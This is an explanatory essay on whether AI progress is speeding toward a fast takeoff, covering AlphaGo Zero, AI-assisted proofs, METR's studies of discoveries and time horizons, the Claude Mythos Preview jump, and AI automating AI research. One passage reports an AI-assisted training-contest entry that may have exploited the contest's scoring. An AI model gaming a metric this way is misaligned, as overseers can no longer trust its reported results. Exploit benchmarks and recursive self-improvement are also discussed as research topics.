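In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and simple rules determine who has surrounded more territory. A computer can therefore score a game as soon as it ends, whereas testing a new training method can be slow. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, used the immediate feedback from each game to go from random moves to superhuman play in about three days.

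### Learning from games against itself

AlphaGo Zero's main component is a neural network that looks at a position and estimates how good each possible move is and which player will win. It starts with random settings, so its first estimates are worthless. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how self-play improves them:

1. Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. This search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
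2. The program plays both sides until the game is over, and the rules give the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its predictions come closer to the actual results.
4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games. The search now starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves still.

Each round consisted of 25,000 games, and the program finished about 200 rounds in 72 hours. Its generation time was therefore about 22 minutes.

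After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero chased captures like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it understood the basics of influence and territory. After 36 hours, it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after several months of training. At 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Its strength rose smoothly over those hours, although the change looked like a jump from outside.

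In that match AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. But training took far more computing than playing. The program played 4.9 million games in the three days of training. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, playing them one at a time would have taken 12 years, so roughly 1,500 games must have been running at once.

DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. The table compares it with earlier versions using Elo ratings, which predict how often one player beats another. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time.

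| Program | Date | Chips used to play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Crazy Stone, a leading program before AlphaGo, rated about 1,900 on this scale, according to Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*.

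### Is Go a precedent for fast takeoff?

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his side of the 2008 argument with Hanson about "foom", a nickname for an explosive takeoff. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialized parts from many companies, which would stop any single project from racing ahead. AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessors without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. It also had a simpler design and came from one laboratory.

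Yudkowsky was also struck by how fast Go programs improved. In about two years, they went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. No program had redesigned itself, so very fast gains might not need recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted losing money by betting against such rapid progress.

An obvious reply is that Go is narrow. A computer can simulate the game exactly, using very little memory, so a program can practice in a perfect copy of it. Nobody has a perfect copy of an economy or a laboratory. Yudkowsky answers that people had the same simple game to practice on and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in days. That is a good argument against treating human learning speeds as a limit, but it doesn't show that an AI could learn as quickly where it has to wait for real-world results.

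The three-day figure also excludes the research that made such fast training possible. The versions of AlphaGo came five to ten months apart, and people designed each one. The largest gain in the table came with AlphaGo Master, which already used the algorithm and network design of AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games. When Silver and colleagues tested the parts of the new design separately, using a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more.

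AlphaGo Zero's rating rose steeply in the first days of its 40-day run and had nearly flattened by the end. Self-play improved the player but did not change the learning method, much as a compiler that compiles itself keeps the same rules. Unlike the compiler, self-play kept producing gains for hundreds of rounds, and by the time they ran out the player was far stronger than the best humans.

### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

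Mathematics is much broader than Go, and AI has recently advanced in it almost as abruptly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 general language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high school competition. Wang, in *Mathematics in the Age of Machines*, notes that AlphaProof, a specialized DeepMind system, was already solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the summer of 2024. General models reached the gold-medal standard a year later.

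In early 2026, AI began to settle minor open problems. On May 20, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a fairly famous problem, the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when certain functions can be reversed (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*).

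In August Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs that make it equal zero) lie on one line, apart from some that are easy to find. The zeros describe how the prime numbers are spread out. Claude's attempt produced a better bound on a related question, but Scientific American reported that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

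In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, showing that the standard equations for fluids can predict infinite speeds. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar reward, and mathematicians had solved only one other since the prizes began in 2000. OpenAI released another 706 results in October. On November 20, a little over three months after Claude's failed attempt, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

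Few people expected this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. These forecasts can't show how many years early the result came, because famous problems aren't solved at a steady rate. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, also has an unfinished proof of about 900 pages. If it turns out to be correct, AI may have brought the result forward by only a short time.

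### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge's proof is a set of 175,187 files in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof contains the statement and every step of the argument in exact form. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) or from something already proved.

Like the rules of Go, the kernel determines the result without a human judge, so an AI can try many more arguments than people could read. Developers can also train models by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers a computer can check. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a study by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, suggests that such training may explain why language models have begun to make discoveries.

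But an AI often learns less from a proof checker's feedback than from the results of Go games. Every game of Go has a winner, and in self-play the opponent is always about equally strong, so even a beginner wins often enough to learn. An AI trying to prove a very hard theorem may fail thousands of times and learn only that each attempt was wrong. It needs problems of gradually increasing difficulty, or some way to tell which failed attempts were promising.

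People also have to make sure that the computer is checking the right statement, because a valid proof of a badly worded theorem would pass. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library dealt with this. Experts had already vetted the library's wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people confirmed that the files compiled, two programs compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the library's version, and several independently written checkers went through the proof itself.

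The volunteers certified the proof the day after its release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked all of it in less than 28 minutes. Writing proofs in Lean used to be much slower than checking them. In September, Claude translated the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). Anthropic had expected this to take years. For mathematical proofs, AI has therefore shortened much of the correction cycle as well as the time to a new result.

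### What people contributed

In a note released with the proof, Alpöge writes that he first combined two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified version of the problem. He then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument builds on one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, and Claude suggested how to replace an ingredient that is hard to find among whole numbers.

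Claude had much less guidance in August. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical decisions to the model. After a first run failed, the prompts also included the words "believe in yourself", according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Afterward, two Anthropic mathematicians examined the result and worked out how it related to earlier research.

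We can't tell from these cases how much expert guidance the final proof needed, because Claude's abilities may have changed between August and November. The Navier–Stokes case is also hard to judge. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been using a particular method on a related problem. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning of their approach, according to Scientific American. OpenAI denies this.

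A computer can verify that a proof is right long before anyone understands why, and people still have a lot of work to do on the Riemann proof. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the full proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide, written with several AI models, that still leaves readers to take thirteen steps from the Lean files. In August, Claude had also helped write a paper of nearly 100 pages on six-dimensional spheres, which the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called "so poorly written", according to Quanta Magazine.

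None of these theorems made the next one easier to find the way one round of self-play improves the next. Results improved because AI companies trained better models and gave them more computing time. Mathematics is therefore good evidence that capability can rise quickly once a computer can check the answers, but the feedback loop depends on the companies' research.

### Have discoveries sped up overall?

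Famous successes could give a misleading impression, so Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR studied the rate of all public discoveries. They used records that AI agents collected from computer security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. They published the study on August 14, 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

Security showed the sharpest change. The table shows how many new vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker might exploit) were disclosed in four widely used sets of software. The last column scales the 2026 figures up to a full year.

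| Software | 2025 | 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts it | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 times |

AI clearly contributed to many of the cURL and OpenSSL discoveries. Only 11% of the Firefox reports and 1.3% of Microsoft's credit AI, although researchers may have used it without mentioning it. Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of flaws disclosed rose by 45%, but the number known to have been used in attacks rose by only 10%. Attacks can come months or years after disclosure, so that gap may close.

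In mathematics, METR found a probable but smaller acceleration. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, doubled between January and July. However, more papers need not mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined a large sample from many fields in June and found that papers did not contain more theorems or other results than before.

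Lists of open problems are a better measure, but they are short. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100, and people solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, they solved two and half of a third. AI contributed to one of the full solutions and to the half. A much longer list of problems from Paul Erdős shows a clearer rise in solutions, but part of that rise began in 2024, and METR could not explain why.

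METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, which is the most puzzling result. It tracked seven measures, nearly all of which a computer can check. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 with no sign of speeding up. The 2025 release of Gurobi, a program that solves planning problems, was only 0.6% faster than the previous one. The closest test to AI research is a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contestants have cut the time about 700-fold since 2019, but AI had made only five of the contributions, which accounted for a small share of the speedup.

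If checkable answers were enough to produce a surge of discoveries, these contests should have been among the first to produce one. METR offers several possible explanations for why they didn't. People may have spent much more on AI searches for security flaws, or models may find some kinds of problem easier than others. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, which would hide the progress that matters most for a takeoff. The study was also early. The AI-discovered algorithm for 3SUM came two months later, though it saves almost no time in practice.

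### Does AI research resemble mathematics?

Patel thinks AI will do even better at AI research than at mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject as well as solve conjectures. AI companies mainly want methods that make models cheaper or more capable, and an experiment can show whether a method does that even if nobody knows why. An AI that tries thousands of combinations of existing ideas could therefore be extremely useful. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

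The AI researcher Sholto Douglas uses the transformer as his main example. He argues that people could have invented it in 2015, two years before they did, because its central idea was already known. This is plausible, but Douglas knew which combination of ideas had worked. A researcher in 2015 would have had to test it against many others that looked equally promising.

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that choosing what to investigate is a large part of mathematics. Someone who asks whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes has already written almost the entire theorem, and only "yes" or "no" is missing. There are too many possible questions to try them all. Ord calculates that a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but had no way to pick out the interesting ones, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned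 out.

AI developers can reward a model for a correct proof, but they have no comparable test for a good question or a promising new field. Ord thinks progress within an established field soon slows as people prove the deep theorems within reach, and that new fields renew progress. On this view, AI could quickly answer the questions people have already asked and then slow down. Ord doesn't consider this a permanent barrier and thinks AI might quickly learn to ask good questions and find promising new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without these abilities.

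For takeoff, the disagreement is about how far AI companies could get with questions they already know how to ask. One is "Does this change let us train an equally good model with less compute?", and progress on that question alone could be very valuable. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything that can be tested, including "make AI better at making AI". Williams raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. AI research consists largely of those two things, so it could speed up even if Williams is right.

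The stronger objection is that experiments take longer than checking a proof, and small experiments give less certain answers. AlphaGo Zero needed about 200 rounds to master Go. If each round of AI improvement required a month-long training run, 200 rounds would take almost 17 years. AI researchers could run many experiments at once and learn more from each, but they would still have to wait for long runs to finish.

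Experiments can also reward the wrong thing. In a contest to train an image-recognition program as fast as possible, one AI-assisted entry reported a time of 1.828 seconds, well below the accepted record. The organizers had not recognized the entry when METR published its study, and METR warned that it may have exploited the way the contest measures success. The proof checker Lean would reject a proof that skipped a step, but no such program exists for checking that a new AI system does what its developers intended. Faster experiments would therefore help developers find more capable systems sooner than they would help them find those systems' faults.

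## Jumps between releases of language models

Proofs of famous theorems show AI's progress in mathematics, but a model can leap ahead there while improving slowly in other subjects. Researchers use two main measures of broader progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many standard tests into one score, and METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI can complete. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to make half a year's progress in two months.

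### Emergent abilities

An older debate shows how easily a test can produce a jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that larger models had but small ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted from the small models' results. On some arithmetic problems, for example, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply.

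Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that apparent jumps were often due to scoring that gave no credit for nearly correct answers. Under such scoring, a ten-digit answer with one wrong digit gets the same score as one with every digit wrong.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
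| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model gets steadily better at predicting individual digits, but its score for fully correct answers barely rises until late. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the sudden jumps became smooth curves.

Giving partial credit doesn't remove all of the jumps. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing on some tests until they had become good enough at predicting text.

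All-or-nothing results can also be the ones that matter. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and awards up to 16 points for steps along the way. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6 points and Claude Mythos 5 averaged 10.8. But Opus 4.8 completed only 2 attacks in 410 attempts, while Mythos 5 completed 132. The difference in points looks moderate, but someone defending a browser would care more about the completed attacks.

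### How the two broad measures work

An average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because models take different tests and old tests become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing people who have sat different exams. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using the formula

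expected score = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ turns the result into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Finding the values that best fit all the known scores can put two models on the same scale even if they were tested on few of the same benchmarks.

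On its capabilities index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. That increase averages about one point every three weeks.

METR's measure has more concrete units. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it is based on how long skilled people take to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents attempt each task six times. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results, showing how its chance of success falls as the time people need rises. The agent's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks at the point where the curve crosses 50%.

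GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and an agent usually finishes much sooner. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work, and that the people it times are new to the project, so an experienced employee might need less time.

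*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al.) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this hardly changed the doubling time for the whole period, which stayed at about 196 days. But for models from 2024 onward, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. At that rate, the horizon was growing roughly tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold on the older trend.

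### The reasoning-model jump

The faster progress began around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning (rewarding successful results) to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first well-known example.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this was a real change. It examined the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score for mathematics, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test. The curves included a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several curves that keep getting steeper, of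 which the steepest was a hyperbola.

Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The result held whether Epoch AI used every record-breaking model or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for. But its results covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a modest change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less in other kinds of work.

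Epoch AI can't say how much of the change came from reasoning itself, because in the same few months companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per question. Several of the steepening curves also made good predictions, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate or rule out progress that keeps accelerating.

*METR Time Horizons* gives one reason to expect the faster trend to fade. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so companies could increase that amount quickly. Once it takes up a large share of their compute, they can no longer increase it so much faster than the rest. The article estimated that a slowdown would most likely come in 2026 or 2027.

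### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. On Anthropic's graph, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161.

To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fitted one line to its record-setting models up to a chosen release and another to those after it. With the break at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

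| Method | Calculation | Progress made in two months | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the gain by the old rate | 8 points ÷ 15.7 points a year | 6.1 months | 4.1 |
| Multiply the time by the rise in slope | 2 months × 4.28 | 8.6 months | 6.6 |

A slope of 67.4 points a year would add about 11 points in two months, but the scores differ by only 8. The methods disagree because Anthropic's slope describes a fitted line, which need not pass through Opus 4.6's actual score. If Opus 4.6 scored a little above the old trend, a line that starts on the trend must rise more in the same two months. Some of the gap may also come from reading the scores off a graph.

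A third calculation uses the slope of the old trend instead of the steep one. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, which it now estimated at 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead. Of the three calculations, this is the closest to how AI Impacts measured jumps in other technologies, because it compares the new model with what the old trend predicted for the same date.

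The rise in slope also depends on where the new line begins. If it begins at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope is only 1.86 times the earlier one, because the same jump is spread over more than four months. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its largest source of uncertainty. Most of them were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a different reasonable selection could have made the jump look larger or smaller.

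### What happened after Mythos Preview

At 67.4 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about 28 more points by September, but they gained far fewer. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, was one point above the old trend, and Opus 4.8 was on it. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were above the trend but roughly level with each other.

In September, Claude Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend by about the same margin as the other recent Mythos models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event" that raised the trend line without making it steeper. Progress up to September therefore looked like a single jump followed by a return to the earlier rate, which was already fast.

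The evidence can't rule out a smaller change in slope. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0 points, a range equal to more than eight months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic also recalculates the whole scale whenever it adds models and tests. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 in the report on Opus 5 and 159.5 in the report on Mythos 5.1, though the model had not changed. Comparing each model's distance from the trend within one report is therefore safer than subtracting scores from different reports.

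Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives chance, catching up with competitors and an unusually large training run as the most plausible explanations for the jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much bigger model. A company can't keep making its models five times bigger every two months. Anthropic credited its human researchers, and did not think AI assistance had doubled its pace of progress.

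### Release dates and missing models

A slope calculated over two months is very sensitive to the announcement date. A gain of 8 points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year, about three times the old rate. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the rate would have been 32 points a year, about twice the old one. Anthropic initially gave access only to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities, so it's debatable whether April 7 counts as a release date.

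More frequent releases can look like faster research. If a company's best internal model improves by one point every month and the company releases a model once a year, its public model is on average six points behind its internal one. Switching to monthly releases cuts the average gap to half a point, so public scores rise unusually fast during the switch even though the research never sped up. To guard against this, Epoch AI also drew straight lines between successive record-setting models and tested the curves on those daily values.

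Some models never appear on the graphs, which can make two ordinary steps look like one large one. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 discusses two models that the company has no plans to release publicly. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, its page still had no time horizons for several recent models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

A jump for one company may also be a small step for the industry. According to Todd, outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch's public index. A reader pointed out that these estimates converted Anthropic's own scores to the public scale to allow comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic had been behind its rivals, so part of its jump was catching up. Epoch AI scored the later Claude Fable 5 at 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which is a lead of less than a month at three weeks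 per point. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic had not led the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### How the scale affects a jump

On an ordinary graph, a rise in the time horizon from 16 hours to 32 looks sixteen times as large as a rise from one hour to two, but on a logarithmic graph they look the same because both are doublings. Steady exponential growth therefore looks like a sudden takeoff on the first graph and a straight line on the second. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in the logarithm of the time horizon, so it was testing whether the doublings were coming faster.

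The size of a jump also depends on the subject. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a special index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks showed a major advance for Mythos Preview in building attacks. Anthropic's tests show that the advance was uneven even within cybersecurity. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known software flaws, the success rate rose from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.6 turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview could do so reliably in a simplified version of the browser.

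The trend can also depend on the required success rate. Todd put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14 hours for 50% success but one hour for 80%. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon grew very quickly when reasoning models arrived, then seemed to return to its earlier growth rate, from a higher level, after OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The 50% horizon did not show this slowdown. Some METR staff suspected that measurement noise had inflated recent 50% results.

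The best models have nearly reached the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the tasks include too few long ones that the models fail. Small decisions in the analysis then affect the estimates more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. At one doubling every three and a half months, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress, which is a quarter of the smallest estimate of the Mythos Preview jump.

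### Compared with jumps in other technologies

The Mythos Preview jump was four to seven months ahead of trend, far below the ten years AI Impacts required for its survey. It was about a tenth the size of the 2008 jump in chess ratings, which was also too small for AI Impacts to count.

Reasoning models may have had a larger total effect. After two years, a time horizon that doubles every three and a half months is about ten times as long as one that doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the faster doubling put AI about two years ahead of the old trend. But this lead built up over many releases, so most of it came from faster growth rather than a single jump.

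If a single release advanced the time horizon by ten years' worth of progress, at one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 145,000. The successor to a model that could handle one-hour tasks would be able to handle tasks requiring about 70 years of full-time work, which METR would have no way of testing. But even the much smaller lead of Mythos Preview could cause engineers to lose a full three-month correction cycle.

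## AI systems that do AI research

Anthropic credited its human researchers with the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities. People also designed each new compiler, chip and version of AlphaGo, however much their tools helped. But AI models may be the first product that can replace the people who improve it. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next, and AI models are getting better at all three.

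### What AI contributes to AI research

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an early example of an AI research system with measured results. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used to train Gemini, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which frees about 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

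Gemini had therefore helped to train its own successor, but only slightly. The operation took up about a twentieth of the training time, so eliminating it entirely would have saved only about 5%. Epoch AI guessed in an article on software progress that training becomes ten times more efficient each year, which amounts to a 1% saving every day and a half.

By 2026 AI companies were handing much more of the work to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) collects some of the companies' figures. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the code the company approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI, agents that run code help train, evaluate and secure future models. But GPT-6 still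 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

AI has also begun to help choose what to investigate, which Ord considers a large part of mathematics. Chan and colleagues cite research in which models were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which ideas would work. In another project, an automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading AI conference, although workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

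None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, projects would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller, if people spend much of the saved time checking the AI's work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about the overall speedup. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff.

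Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team began its work at Anthropic on August 12 and finished on October 29, putting in as many hours as two or three full-time employees would have. The team studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

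METR compared the growth of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of that earlier period already included the faster progress that came with reasoning models. Bot Mutiny reports these results:

| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
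| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making almost two years of progress in one. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make the comparison with their models misleading. All these numbers concern tasks with clear instructions and measurable results, and many of the benchmarks have become too easy for the newest models.

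Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's scores for unreleased Anthropic models rule out a single jump in progress. Based on Anthropic's public models alone, progress up to September looked like one jump at Mythos Preview and then a return to the old rate. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9.

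But the jump could still account for nearly half of the speedup if Anthropic kept its lead. A year at 1.9 times the old rate produces almost eleven months of extra progress, and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's rate of progress is about 0.7, so AI would be making that progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

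Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on this material but couldn't publish the material itself. Seeing it might not settle the matter, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and the researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

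Bot Mutiny mentions other weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

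A small difference in the estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

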